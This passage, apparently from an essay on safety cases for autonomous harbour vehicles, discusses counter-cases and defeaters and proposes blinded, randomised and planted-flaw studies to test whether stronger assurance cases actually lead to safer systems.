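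Defeaters are a more direct answer, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest going as far as writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. A counter-case helps only if its writers want it to succeed. A team under pressure could list 40 weak defeaters and dismiss them all, producing a paperwork exercise like the Nimrod safety case. The harbour authority could reduce this risk by choosing the critic itself and asking which defeaters led to a change in the design, the tests or the claim, and it should be suspicious if none did.

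### Testing whether stronger cases mean safer systems

The reply to the Nimrod criticism depends on an untested assumption that systems with better cases are safer. To test it, independent assessors would grade the cases for many similar vehicles before they entered service, without knowing who had built them. Other investigators would then count collisions and guard interventions without knowing the grades.

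Suppose the vehicles with strong cases had 100 interventions in 10,000 missions, and those with weak cases had 150 in the same number. If every mission were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 500 such comparisons. But vehicles from one company share designs and operating practices, so the study would need many companies as well as many missions. It would also have to compare vehicles doing similar work. A regulator may demand stronger cases for more dangerous jobs, which would make strong cases look harmful.

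Even a clear result might only mean that careful companies both write good cases and build good vehicles. Researchers could separate the effect of the case from that of the company's care by randomly assigning some projects to write a full case with an outside critic and others to follow their usual process, then comparing the hazards each group removed before launch and the failures that followed.

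A cheaper experiment would test the reviewers. Researchers could plant known flaws in realistic assurance cases, such as an assumption shared by two supposedly independent arguments, and compare how many flaws reviewers find with and without a list of defeaters (reasons a claim might be false). If experienced reviewers missed most of the flaws with or without the list, passing review would give a regulator little reason to trust a case.
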